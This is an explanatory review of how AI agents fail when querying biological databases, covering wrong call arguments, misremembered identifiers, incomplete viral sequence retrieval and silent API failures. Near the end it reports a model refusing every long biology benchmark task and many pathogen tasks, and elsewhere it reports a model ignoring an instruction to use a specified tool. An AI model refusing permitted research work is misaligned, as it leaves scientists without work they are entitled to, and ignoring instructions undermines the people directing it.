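Gao and colleagues sorted the errors in failed calls into missing arguments, extra arguments and wrong values, and one call can contain all three. Failed calls with an extra argument made up 34.9% of the test set for GPT-5.1, 8.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those with wrong values made up 28.9%, 10.9% and 8.2%, in the same order, and those with missing arguments made up between 5.0% and 5.8%. After training, Qwen3-4B had 1.6% or less in every category. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's failed calls contained an extra argument, which suggests one recurring mistake more than poor knowledge of biology.

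These percentages appear to leave out calls that succeeded with the wrong arguments, although some of the paper's own examples are of that kind:

- If a model omits the species when it asks Ensembl for related genes, it can receive genes related to those of another organism.
- If it adds a "canonical" setting to a request for a variant's effects, Ensembl reports only the effect on the main version of each gene's transcript. A harmful effect on another version disappears from the reply.
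- If it chooses "blastp" instead of "tblastn", BLAST compares a protein with known proteins when the question called for a comparison with translated DNA.

The reader of the final answer has no sign that any of this happened.

### Do better calls lead to better answers?

Gao and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 answer all 1,408 test questions in three ways: without tools, with the reply to the reference call, and with the reply to a call written by the trained Qwen3-4B. Two people with bioinformatics backgrounds compared each assisted answer with the unassisted one.

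| Judgement | Reference call | Call by trained Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted answer better | 90.3% | 75.3% |
| Unassisted answer better | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Both good | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Both bad | 3.3% | 11.2% |

The paper's headline figures, 94.2% and 84.5%, split ties evenly between the two sides, so the raw figures are more informative. With the reference call, the assisted answer was worse than the unassisted one, or both were bad, on 5.1% of questions. With the trained model's call, this rose to 17.5%. The difference of about 12 percentage points is a rough estimate of how often an imperfect call spoiled the answer, even with the best caller in the study.

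The comparison favors the tools because, for the unassisted answers, GPT-5.1 was instructed to give its best plausible answer and not to say that it didn't know, so it had to guess at details of specific records. The experiment is good evidence that database replies improve answers. It doesn't show how much a model specially trained to write the calls adds, because GPT-5.1 never wrote its own calls for comparison.

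### Errors by task in GeneTuring and GeneHop

Classifying errors by hand can show roughly which step failed. *Beyond GeneGPT* reports such a classification for OpenBioLLM, a system in which a controller passes each question to separate agents for NCBI's E-utilities, BLAST and web search. The version examined used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the controller and 14-billion-parameter models as the agents.

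Most GeneTuring tasks need one fact. GeneHop, a smaller benchmark from the developers of GeneGPT, has questions that require several lookups in sequence. For example, to say what the gene associated with a given SNP does, the agent has to find the gene and then look up its function. Each task in the table has 50 questions, and some errors still earned partial credit.

| Task | Score | Wrong arguments | Retrieved data insufficient | Other errors |
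|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneTuring: find the official symbol for an alias | 0.92 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GeneTuring: name the genes linked to a disease | 0.76 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| GeneTuring: locate a gene | 0.66 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| GeneTuring: locate a SNP | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GeneTuring: match DNA to the human genome | 0.46 | 0 | 49 | 1 |
| GeneTuring: match DNA to a species | 0.82 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| GeneTuring: convert an Ensembl code | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
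| GeneTuring: find the gene linked to a SNP | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GeneTuring: decide whether a gene codes for a protein | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GeneHop: find a SNP's gene and its function | 0.85 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GeneHop: find where a disease's genes lie | 0.79 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GeneHop: find the aliases of a gene from its DNA | 0.85 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Wrong arguments caused 26 of the 38 GeneHop errors but none of the 96 GeneTuring errors. The agents searched for the wrong term, confused NCBI's gene database with OMIM (a catalogue of genetic disorders), or mixed up the function for full records with the one for summaries. These mistakes are more likely in a chain of calls, because the agent has to take a value from one reply and put it in the right place in the next.

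All 15 errors on SNPs and gene function were of this type. The same system found the gene for a SNP without error in GeneTuring, so the difficulty lies in the extra step from gene to function. The score of 0.85 is consistent with all 15 answers earning half a point for being partly right. A user could easily mistake such answers for complete ones.

With larger, 32-billion-parameter models as the tool agents, the score on SNPs and gene function fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and on disease genes from 0.79 to 0.69. The larger agents often tried to read genes and locations directly from an OMIM summary, while the smaller ones looked up the disease, its genes and each location in turn.

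Errors labelled "retrieved data insufficient" can also come from the benchmark or from a poor query. For matching DNA to the human genome, many answers named the right chromosome but gave positions from a different version of the genome than the answer key used, which is partly a problem with the benchmark. The 17 failures to locate a gene are harder to blame on the database, because NCBI Gene normally lists a gene's chromosome. In an earlier test, a model looking for the gene RGS16 left out the setting that sorts results by relevance, and less relevant records came first.

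### Letting fixed code build the query

To reduce mistakes in calls, developers can have the model write less of each one. OpenBioLLM's E-utilities agent fills in a structured form instead of composing a web address, and fixed code always adds settings such as the sort order. The original GeneGPT instructions included the sort order in the worked examples but not in the documentation.

In *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)*, the model first classifies the question, and the software retrieves a prewritten plan for that type. The model then extracts details such as the gene's name, fixed code queries NCBI, and the model reads the reply. In tests of 50 models on GeneTuring, those with 7 to 10 billion parameters scored between about 88% and 97%. When models of this size used GeneGPT's method, their scores were lower and much more variable, often because they wrote bad web addresses or misread the replies.

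The smallest models still struggled. One with a billion parameters scored 39%, so even classifying questions and copying out names requires some ability. The developers had also corrected GeneTuring's answer key, so the scores can't be compared directly with older ones. The larger limitation is that the nine question types were known in advance and each had its own plan. With hundreds of types, the model could choose the wrong plan instead of writing the wrong query.

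### Choosing among a hundred tools

OpenBioLLM made just one wrong choice of tool in 134 classified errors, but its controller had only three agents to choose from. Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, tested a much harder choice outside biology. They started from a public set of questions about 11 databases, on subjects such as football, schools and toxicology. Each question came with a correct query in SQL, a standard language for databases. They converted the queries into more than 2,500 working tools in three versions:

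- The first version has seven general tools, such as "filter" and "sort", which a model must combine in the right order.
- The second replaces many arguments with separate tools, and offers a model 49 of them per question on average.
- The third has a specific tool for each question, so one call is enough, but the model has to find it among 125 tools on average.

The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, all from 2024. When they had to write all their calls at once, the best completion rates were 7%, 16% and 47% for the three versions. Four models also worked as agents, which could call a tool and read the result for up to ten rounds. The best rates then rose to 15%, 17% and 50%. Current models would probably do better, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful than the absolute figures.

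Having fewer tools made the choice easier but didn't prevent all failures. When Elder and colleagues removed 90% of the tools from the third version but kept the right one, the GPT-4o agent completed 71% of the tasks. Specific tool descriptions also helped. When the researchers replaced tool and argument names with meaningless codes, performance in the third version fell only slightly because each tool still had a specific description. In the other two versions, where the descriptions were generic, it fell almost to zero.

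Some models did better writing SQL than using the tools. In the first version, Llama 3.3 answered 45% of the questions with SQL and none with the seven tools. Many of the tool failures were malformed calls, often because a model didn't follow the required format for linking one call to the next. In the third version, where one call was enough, most models did better with tools than with SQL.

An agent can misuse even a well-described parameter. To answer one question about a footballer's defensive work rate on a particular day, an agent has to shorten each stored date before comparing it with the date in the question, but it can learn this only by looking at the data. Biological databases pose similar problems, such as Ensembl's label "NextGen:All". An agent is more likely to avoid these mistakes if it first queries the database for its accepted values.

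### Identifiers written from memory

A correctly formed call to the right database still fails if the agent supplies the wrong identifier from memory. Pericharla and colleagues tested whether more training would help by fine-tuning models on part of a vocabulary and then asking about terms left out of the training data. The model trained on gene symbols could work out some of the new terms, but the models trained on the Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology could not. Because the codes in these ontologies are arbitrary, a model must look up any it has not memorised.

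Translating a code from one database to another is particularly hard. *MetaBench* (2025) tested this on metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use. Eleven models were asked to answer from memory which code in the KEGG database corresponds to HMDB0004148 in the Human Metabolome Database, and none gave the correct code, C13691. Across the whole task, accuracy was below 1% without web search and between 20% and 41% with it.

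Checking that a code exists catches few errors. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms. These were the results when the researchers marked the exact phrases to code:

| Model | Right code | Real code, wrong concept | Code not in the current US edition |
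|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

For Claude Opus 4.6, an existence check would have caught only about a quarter of the errors. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used that product to produce part of the answer key. They also counted slightly broader or narrower concepts as wrong, so the middle column may be too high. The last column doesn't depend on the key, but some of its codes were obsolete or came from another country's edition, so a check against an old copy of the vocabulary could have accepted them.

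Born and colleagues also let the models choose from five candidate codes retrieved by text similarity. This nearly eliminated nonexistent codes, but Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 55.3% to 25.5%. A model can't choose the right code from the list if retrieval missed it.

A search by name can also return the wrong identifier. In the tests for *Beyond GeneGPT*, a model was asked for the official symbol of the gene GalNAc-T4. It ignored the capitalisation and answered GALNT4, but the benchmark's answer was POC1B-GALNT4. In another question, "TFA" was meant as an alias, but it is also the official symbol of a different gene, which NCBI listed first.

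Models are also unreliable at judging whether a name and a code belong together. Saadi and Wang (2026) tested this in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* using SMILES, a way of writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. They gave models of 7 to 72 billion parameters the structure of one drug with the name of a similar drug, and asked whether the two matched. The models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the false pairs. When asked to identify the drug in a mismatched pair, they usually went by the name and ignored the structure. A program can avoid relying on the model's judgement by fetching the record and comparing its name and structure with the agent's.

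### PRAXIS and its reviewer gate

PRAXIS, built by Ma and colleagues, uses code to make such comparisons. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote cases from memory, it made identifier errors in 13 of the 30 drug cases (43%) and 3 of the 10 cryo-electron microscopy cases (30%), but none in the other three domains.

The zero error rates are limited evidence because each comes from only ten cases. An agent with a true error rate of 20% would still get all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Claude also wrote the cases, so it may have favoured famous proteins and genes whose codes it remembered, whereas an agent checking a user's list has to handle any obscure proteins on it.

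The PRAXIS code looks up each identifier in the relevant database, checks that the entry fits the task, and puts the identifier into one of three classes. "Executable" identifiers are valid and can go straight into the analysis. "Repairable" identifiers have an error that the code can correct. "Unsafe" identifiers lead to no entry, the wrong entry or a doubtful one, and the system blocks them or sends them to a person.

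For drugs, the code looks up the name in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and compares the structures. Ma and colleagues report that it repaired all 13 drug errors. They judged 12 of the repairs acceptable and sent one to human review because the correct form of the molecule was unclear. Without the check, 10 of the 30 drug cases would have gone forward with the wrong molecule or an uncertain three-dimensional form. But two of the 13 errors were invalid DOIs, and the paper doesn't explain how looking up a molecule's name would repair them.

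The reviewer gate applies the same principle to the whole task by checking plans and results against required fields, biology-specific rules and a store of past failures. If a field is missing, a parameter conflicts with earlier cases, a tool fails or a result looks unreliable, the system must plan again, repeat the step or label the result as low confidence before it continues to the report. In one example, PRAXIS rejected a plan to use a single program to screen drugs against a cancer protein, and noted that results for the normal protein don't carry over to a drug-resistant form.

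There is less evidence for the gate than for the identifier check. In a test on 55 tasks, the system's full store of cases, rules and procedures reduced unsafe recommendations from 58% to 22%, but the researchers varied the information in the prompt and didn't test the gate separately. The code isn't public, so other groups can't easily test it separately either.

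## Does the agent retrieve every record that matches?

A program can check an identifier by opening its record, but this won't show which records are missing from a list. A few missing records can change a result, for example when biologists design a diagnostic test that must detect every circulating strain.

Most of the evidence on whether agents retrieve every matching record comes from virology. Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, tested six agents on VirBench, a set of 120 requests for viral sequences. They also built gget virus, a program that carries out such requests with fixed code. The sequences come from NCBI Virus, a website that combines records from several databases, including GenBank, which holds all the sequences researchers submit, and RefSeq, which holds annotated reference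 sequences.

### Why a complete set is harder to get than one record

An agent that collects a set of records, unlike one that looks up a single gene, has to work out when it has everything, and large databases send their results in pages. NCBI's Datasets API returns at most 1,000 records at a time, so the agent has to request page after page until none are left. NCBI holds more than 1.5 million influenza A records and more than 9 million for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Downloading them all this way would take about 1,500 requests for influenza A and 9,000 for SARS-CoV-2. If a download fails partway, the agent has no simple way to resume it, and the partial file can look like a complete one.

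The agent could avoid most of these pages by asking only for the records it needs. The website has filters for this, but the API lacks many of them:

| Filter | Website | Datasets API |
|---|---|---|
| Host and place | Yes | Yes |
| Earliest release date | Yes | Yes |
| Latest release date | Yes | No |
| Date of sample collection | Yes | No |
| Sequence length | Yes | No |
| Gene or protein | Yes | No |
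| Samples grown in a laboratory | Yes | No |

Software that uses the API therefore has to download more records than it needs and apply the remaining filters itself. For human viral sequences from Switzerland released before 2000, the website finds 47 records. The closest API request covers an estimated 186,208, and it failed with an internal error when Nasri and colleagues tried it. But the website's date filter moves the start date by one day and excludes the end date, so a user who wants all of 2025 has to enter 2 January 2025 to 1 January 2026.

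Even an agent that downloads every page can miss records by looking in the wrong field. One VirBench request is for influenza A sequences from Korea that meet several other conditions. Three records match, but their location field is empty and their region field contains only "Asia". The country appears only in the name of the virus, as in "A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2)". An agent that filters on the location field will find none of them. Searching the names too will find all three, but it can also return wrong records. A search for "Guinea", for instance, could match influenza strains from guinea fowl, because the names of animal strains include the host.

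Limits on search results cause omissions in other sciences too. *LitCurate* (2026) describes a system that builds a database of mineral properties from scientific papers. Its developers checked the database for 50 papers that belonged in it and found 13 missing. Nine of those never reached the system because the bibliographic index OpenAlex didn't return them within the limit on results per query.

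### Does the agent notice that records are missing?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this outside biology in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match the name, and the researchers varied how much of this the search result showed.

When the search showed one reservation along with a count of two, 23 of 36 older models went ahead in more than half of their runs across all such tasks. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record and never acted without asking. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. A note in the result that others might match cut this to 3% to 14%. When the same warning was in the tool's description instead, they acted in 38%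 to 81% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues also show mathematically that a better model can't solve the problem when a tool gives no sign that more records exist. If every lookup gives the same replies whether one record matches or two, the agent can't tell the cases apart, so it must act without first asking the user equally often in both. The same reasoning applies to a list of viral sequences that stops at 1,000 with no total and no link to the next page. Among the general-purpose tools in Zhao and colleagues' sample that cap their results, about two in five gave no sign that more records existed.

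A sign that a reply is incomplete helps only if the agent then requests the rest. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of logs from one public service that connects agents to tools. The analysis found that no agent ever requested the second part of a long reply.

### How the six agents did on VirBench

The VirBench requests cover 40 pathogens and combine one to nine filters, with a median of six. A diagnostics team contributed 58 of the requests from its regular work. Nasri and colleagues ran each request by hand on the NCBI Virus website to get the correct count, which ranged from 0 to 3,226 with a median of 22. Most of the correct sets are therefore small, and it is hard to find them among a huge number of candidates.

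Each agent received every request three times and had to reply with the number of matching sequences. The Claude and GPT models could search the web and run Python code. They had up to 25 turns, and each run of code could take up to 120 seconds. Biomni, which used Claude Sonnet 4, and Edison Analysis are research agents that manage their own tools. The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to use gget virus.

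| System | Accuracy without gget virus | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Without gget virus, agents under-counted when they stopped before the last page of results or failed to combine the pages. They over-counted when they applied filters incorrectly, and for some agents this was the more common error. Accuracy fell sharply when a request had more than three or four filters, as most requests in the benchmark do. Agents had particular trouble with filters that require flexible text matching, such as the submitter's country. Accuracy was among the lowest on requests for Marburg virus, influenza A or all viruses.

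The test's limits may explain some of the under-counting. An agent would have to fetch more than 12 pages a second to download every influenza A record in one 120-second run of code, although it could spread the work over several runs.

The scores could also be too high, because VirBench compares only the counts. An agent that missed one matching record and included one wrong record would still get full marks.

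### One Ebola request and its consequences

In *Paving the way for agents in biology*, an essay published by Anthropic, Luebbert (2026), a co-author of the VirBench paper, follows one request through to the research that depends on it. The request was for Zaire ebolavirus sequences from people in Africa, sampled between 1 January and 20 June 2014. Each sequence needed at least 15,200 letters, with no more than 1,900 ambiguous ones, and laboratory-grown samples were excluded. The API can filter by virus, host and place, so the agent has to check the other five conditions itself.

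The correct count was 266. Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 sequences in its first run, 15 in its second and 5 in its third. VirBench has three measures for such results:

- **Accuracy** is the share of runs with exactly the right count. No run returned 266, so the accuracy is 0.
- **Stability** is 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is the mean of the counts and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Here μ is 42 and σ is about 45.4, so the stability is 1/(1 + 45.4/42), or about 0.48.
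- **Error magnitude** is log₁₀(MAE + 1), where MAE is the mean absolute error, the average distance from the correct count. The three runs were off by 160, 251 and 261, so the MAE is 224 and the error magnitude is log₁₀(225), or about 2.35.

The stability figure uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of runs. The sample version, which divides by one less, would give about 0.43. Nasri and colleagues consider it major instability when the standard deviation is as large as the mean, which corresponds to a stability of 0.5.

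A perfectly stable agent can still be wrong. If Claude had returned 5 sequences every time, its stability would have been 1, but its accuracy would still have been 0. GPT-5.5 had an average stability of 1.00 without gget virus, yet 8.7% of its answers were wrong, so it must have repeated most of its errors in nearly the same form.

The logarithm in the error magnitude keeps a few very large errors from dominating the average, and the added 1 gives a perfect result a score of 0. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.66 over all requests, a typical error of about 45 records. GPT-5.2-pro averaged 0.56, or about 3 records.

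In the Ebola example, the missing records changed the estimated date of the outbreak's origin. Researchers can arrange viral sequences in a family tree and estimate when their most recent common ancestor existed. The manually selected sequences gave a date in January 2014, which agrees with earlier studies. Claude's set of 106 sequences looked plausible but gave a date in April 2014. It contained none from Guinea, where the epidemic began, so it probably lacked some of the oldest branches of the tree. The other two sets were visibly incomplete, and one gave a date in 1922. A virologist would immediately reject that date but could easily accept April 2014.

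Luebbert describes a similar problem with two antibody treatments, maftivimab and MBP134. The team looked for existing mutations at the places where the antibodies attach to the virus. Claude's first set of sequences gave nearly the same results as a manual search. The second missed most of the mutated positions, and the third showed different ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the six systems, so a newer model would make errors this large less often than these examples suggest. But an error like the one in the first run could go unnoticed with any model, because nothing about the result looked unusual.

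### How gget virus builds a complete set

gget virus is a deterministic retrieval layer, which means that its code turns the same query into the same complete set of records every time. Nasri and colleagues define this formally. For a query q and a fixed state of the database D, the result R(q, D) must be a single, uniquely defined set. It has to contain every record that meets the conditions and no others, however the software divides the work into pages and whatever order the replies arrive in. Recall and precision are then both 100%.

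The agent supplies the virus and all the filters in one command. The program then works as follows:

1. It requests short descriptions of the records from the Datasets API, using every filter the API supports, and collects all the pages. For SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A, it downloads files that NCBI has prepared in advance.
2. It applies the filters that need only these descriptions, such as sequence length and collection date, and lists the identifiers that remain.
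3. If a filter depends on detailed annotations, such as the presence of a certain protein, it fetches the GenBank records for those identifiers and removes the ones that don't qualify.
4. It downloads the remaining sequences and applies any filters that depend on the sequence itself, such as the number of ambiguous letters.
5. It saves the sequences, their descriptions and a summary of the run, including the number of records left after filtering.

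To filter by location, gget virus searches the location, the region and the name of the virus, so it finds the three Korean influenza records. The order of its steps also avoids needless downloads. In one example, a user wants the SARS-CoV-2 sequences released in 2025 that contain the surface glycoprotein. NCBI's command-line program can supply only a 284-gigabyte file of all 9.2 million SARS-CoV-2 records, while gget virus delivers the 115,987 matching records in 3.8 gigabytes.

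Server errors could still make a set incomplete. If a request fails, gget virus tries again with a different batch size. If the API can't apply a filter to a particular virus, the program removes that filter from the request and applies it locally. If these measures also fail, the run summary lists the missing pages and gives a command for resuming the download, according to scverse's *gget virus* documentation. An agent has to read the status line in that summary, because a failed run can also end with a final count of "0" sequences.

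These precautions helped even without an agent. Nasri and colleagues ran all 120 requests every hour for a day. gget virus succeeded in all 2,880 runs, while NCBI's API and command-line program, with a simple filtering script added, succeeded in 2,543 and 2,598 respectively.

Fixed code can still be consistently wrong. The NCBI website also follows fixed rules, but its protein filter accepts only exact matches, including capitalisation. For one HIV-1 query it found 274 records, while gget virus found 309 because it ignored capitalisation. VirBench uses the website's counts as its correct answers, so it would score the more complete result as an error on a request like this one. A retrieval program also can't find a record by its collection date if the laboratory entered the wrong date.

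### What the tool fixed

With gget virus, the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 74 percentage points to 10. Average stability was between 0.92 and 1.00, and the agents generally needed less time and fewer tool calls. GPT-5.5 was wrong in about one run in 350.

These figures leave out runs that failed or gave no readable count. GPT-5.5 had 16 such runs without gget virus and 8 with it. Counting them all as wrong would lower its accuracy to about 87% without the tool and 97% with it, so the tool would still improve accuracy.

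In the most common remaining error, agents received a correct set from gget virus, then reapplied some of the filters and made mistakes. They could have avoided this by copying the final count from the run summary. Other agents processed only part of a large sequence file, or called the program with the wrong settings even after the researchers had repeatedly revised its documentation.

In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro did not use gget virus, although it was instructed to. It gave about four wrong counts in its 345 scored runs, and the researchers excluded another 15 runs, so it must have reached the right count another way in at least a few of those 25.

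The same researchers created the benchmark and the tool, and they designed the tool to reproduce the website that supplied the correct counts, so a high score was likely. They also gave the agents documentation adapted for agents along with gget virus, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the code from that of the instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI contributed computing credits, and the paper's co-authors include employees of NCBI and Anthropic. Anyone can inspect the code of gget virus, but VirBench is available only on request, to keep the answers out of models' training data. An independent group could test the tool more convincingly with its own set of requests.

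### Is the database or the model the bottleneck?

Luebbert attributes most of the variation in the agents' results to the infrastructure, and compares biological databases to an old city whose streets are too narrow for cars. Nasri agrees, saying "We cannot simply prompt our way out of this data bottleneck" in the Hasso Plattner Institute's profile *Nasri Ferdous solves a globally known problem in bioinformatics*.

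Their own results only partly support this. Without gget virus, Claude Sonnet 4 was 16.9% accurate and Claude Opus 4.7 was 83.2% accurate, although both had the same tools and used the same awkward APIs. GPT-5.5 without gget virus did almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4 with it. On these requests, a better model could largely make up for not having gget virus.

This was possible because gget virus gets its data from public APIs that the agents could also use. An agent that wrote equivalent code would find the same records. Of the website filters that Nasri and colleagues compared, only assembly completeness was impossible to reproduce from the APIs. A stronger model won't help with that filter until NCBI makes the information available.

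Newer models may also find good tools without instructions. In one run of the test without gget virus, GPT-5.5 found and used the program on its own. That was the only one of its three runs on that request to produce the right count.

Luebbert accepts that the benefit of such tools may fall close to zero as models improve, but argues that agents still shouldn't have to work out the same retrieval from scratch each time, because this can be slow, expensive and hard to audit. The argument is persuasive for a database like NCBI Virus, where many laboratories need the same kinds of query. It is weaker for a small database with few users, because someone may not have written a tool for it, and the result then depends on the agent's own ability.

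Published VirBench scores stop at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The closest evidence for later models comes from a test of collecting many facts from the open web. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, ran the test on four models, including Claude Opus 5. In OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with an F1 of 84.0%. F1 combines precision and recall, so a list with 84% of each would get this score.

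Web pages rarely offer exact filters or a total count, so this score doesn't show how the same model would do on VirBench. Still, given the score, newer models probably haven't solved complete retrieval in general.

Safety rules complicate any new test on viruses. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused every long task in the company's biology benchmarks and tended to refuse tasks on pathogens, among others. Refusals can also change a ranking, as they did in the pathogen analysis test in LatchBio's *We can detect new pathogens in days*. Claude Opus 5 led with a pass rate of 50.3% when refusals were excluded, but fell to 42.3%, behind Grok 4.6 at 44.1%, when they counted as failures. A virologist whose agent refuses a request can still run gget virus directly, since the program doesn't need a language model.

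## What is lost or misread between the database and the answer?

An agent can open the right record, or retrieve a complete set of records with a program like gget virus, and still give a wrong answer. The API or the wrapper may leave out part of a record, or the agent may misunderstand a value, and neither problem produces an error message.

### Calls that only appear to succeed

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, call an interaction a silent failure if it meets three conditions:

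1. The call appears to succeed.
2. The returned information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
3. Nothing adequately informs the agent or the user of the problem.

If a reply contains only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records", the omission can go unnoticed. A timeout is easier to notice because the agent receives an error and can report it.

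Silent failures are common in the databases that biologists use. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 returned at least one wrong or shortened result without reporting an error. NCBI Gene, for example, expects a restriction to human genes inside the search text, as "human[orgn]", and ignores "organism=human" if a program sends it as a separate setting. In one search, a misnamed filter raised the number of results from 1,567 to 37,885. In a similar test, ChEMBL's count was 691 times too large.

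An agent that asked for human genes and received the number 37,885 would probably report that 37,885 human genes match, even though the number came from a search of all species. Singh and colleagues call it silent amplification when a limitation that does little harm in the API becomes a false statement once the agent treats the reply as complete evidence.

A large wrong result can be harder to notice than an empty one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The search returned 28,417 people when they wrote the range as "51,200", the format the server expected. It returned 160,884 when they wrote "51-200", exactly as many as with no size limit, because the server had discarded the filter and still reported success.

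### How the ToolUniverse audit worked

Singh and colleagues looked for silent failures in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects language models to scientific databases and software. According to *ToolUniverse* (2025), the platform gives each tool a plain-language description and a schema (a machine-readable definition of the tool's inputs) so that any model can call it.

They randomly sampled 63 databases and other resources, which have more than 285 wrappers in ToolUniverse. The audit, published in September 2026, then had four steps:

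1. Cursor, a coding agent running Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each resource's documentation, release notes and reported bugs. It listed suspected faults, mostly places where the website, the API and the wrapper disagreed.
2. For each suspected fault, the researchers prepared queries with real identifiers that would expose it. One query asked for the disorder score of each position in a protein from the DisProt database, along with a list of every returned field. The queries didn't ask the agent to judge whether its results were complete.
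3. AntiGravity, a command-line agent running the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, carried out the queries through ToolUniverse. If the first run showed the fault, the agent ran four more queries on it. Otherwise it ran two more.
4. Cursor judged the logs of these runs. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand, and repeated tests through the APIs and ToolUniverse.

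The human check confirmed 91 failures. The API layer accounted for 52 of them and the wrapper for 25. The other 14 came from the resource itself or from the agent, or had no clear origin. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking (20).

The 91 failures make up 46% of the test cases, but this isn't an estimate of how often ordinary lookups fail, because every case began as a suspected fault and its query was designed to trigger that fault. The same applies to the figures for single resources, such as 75% for Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity. The rate in ordinary use depends on the questions people ask, since a missing field affects only those whose questions depend on it. It is also unclear how representative the 15 resources are, because the paper describes them in one place as randomly selected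 and in another as chosen for having suspected faults that the researchers could investigate.

### Seven places where a failure can start

Singh and colleagues assigned each failure to one of seven places between the database and the answer.

| Where the failure starts | Example |
|---|---|
| The resource itself | AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, lists "Progenomes" as a habitat, but it is a genome database |
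| The API lacks a whole function | KEGG, a database of genes and pathways, has an online tool for mapping a user's genes onto pathways, but its API doesn't |
| The API lacks part of a function | AMPSphere's website shows how likely a peptide is to kill microbes, but its API leaves this out |
| The wrapper lacks a whole function | AMPSphere's API gives totals for the entire database, but no ToolUniverse tool requests them |
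| The wrapper lacks part of a function | ClinVar's API shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops this field |
| The agent can't use the output | The human check found no case, but some replies were nearly as large as the amount of text the model can take in at once |
| The agent misreads the output | The agent took a logarithmic score from ChIP-Atlas, a database of protein binding sites, for a generic confidence score |

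Some of the labels are doubtful. The researchers classified the absence of KEGG's sequence annotation tool as a wrapper failure, although they say the API lacks the tool too. In another case, a wrapper left out a field, but they classified the failure as a misreading by the agent. They also reported that ChIP-Atlas has no API for comparing two groups of experiments, but *ChIP-Atlas 3.0* (Zou, Ohta and Oki, 2024) describes one. The split between API and wrapper is therefore approximate. A few changed labels would not alter the broader result, since the API and wrapper together account for 77 of the 91 failures.

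### Values that lose their qualifiers

Many of the missing fields were qualifiers, details that limit what a value means, such as its unit, quality or supporting evidence. When a qualifier is missing, the agent can reach a wrong conclusion even if every value it reads is correct.

ClinVar gives each variant an overall classification based on the classifications that laboratories submit, but some submissions don't count towards it. The website marks each submission "C" or "N" to show whether it contributes. The API returns the same information in the field "ContributesToAggregateClassification", but the ToolUniverse wrapper for submitted records doesn't pass this field to the agent.

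Suppose four laboratories classify a variant as pathogenic (disease-causing) and two classify it as benign, but only the four pathogenic classifications count. A person on the website could see that all the contributing laboratories agree. An agent relying on the wrapper would see a four-to-two split and might report that the classification is disputed. ToolUniverse also leaves out the age, sex and clinical features of the people the laboratories observed with the variant, so the agent couldn't use those details to explain the apparent disagreement.

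Other resources lost qualifiers in similar ways:

- BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, has estimates of how complete and how contaminated each genome is. The wrapper drops them, so the agent can't tell a good genome from a poor one.
- Expression Atlas returns values for gene activity without saying whether the unit is TPM or FPKM. These are two ways of adjusting the raw measurements, and they give different numbers.
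- CIViC, a database on cancer variants, separates individual pieces of evidence from assertions, which combine them. The agent received the two without a clear distinction, so it could count an assertion as additional evidence.
- ChIP-Atlas files experiments on phospho-SMAD3, a form of the protein SMAD3 that carries a phosphate group, under plain "SMAD3". An agent that reads only this label can't tell which form the experiment studied.

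An agent can also drop a qualifier before it sends the query. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars through an API whose description listed only "used or new". The server also accepted "cpo", but all 23 calls specified "used". The server returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. Checking the reply alone could not reveal the mistake, because the server answered the query it received. Someone has to compare the query with the original question.

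### What a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 means

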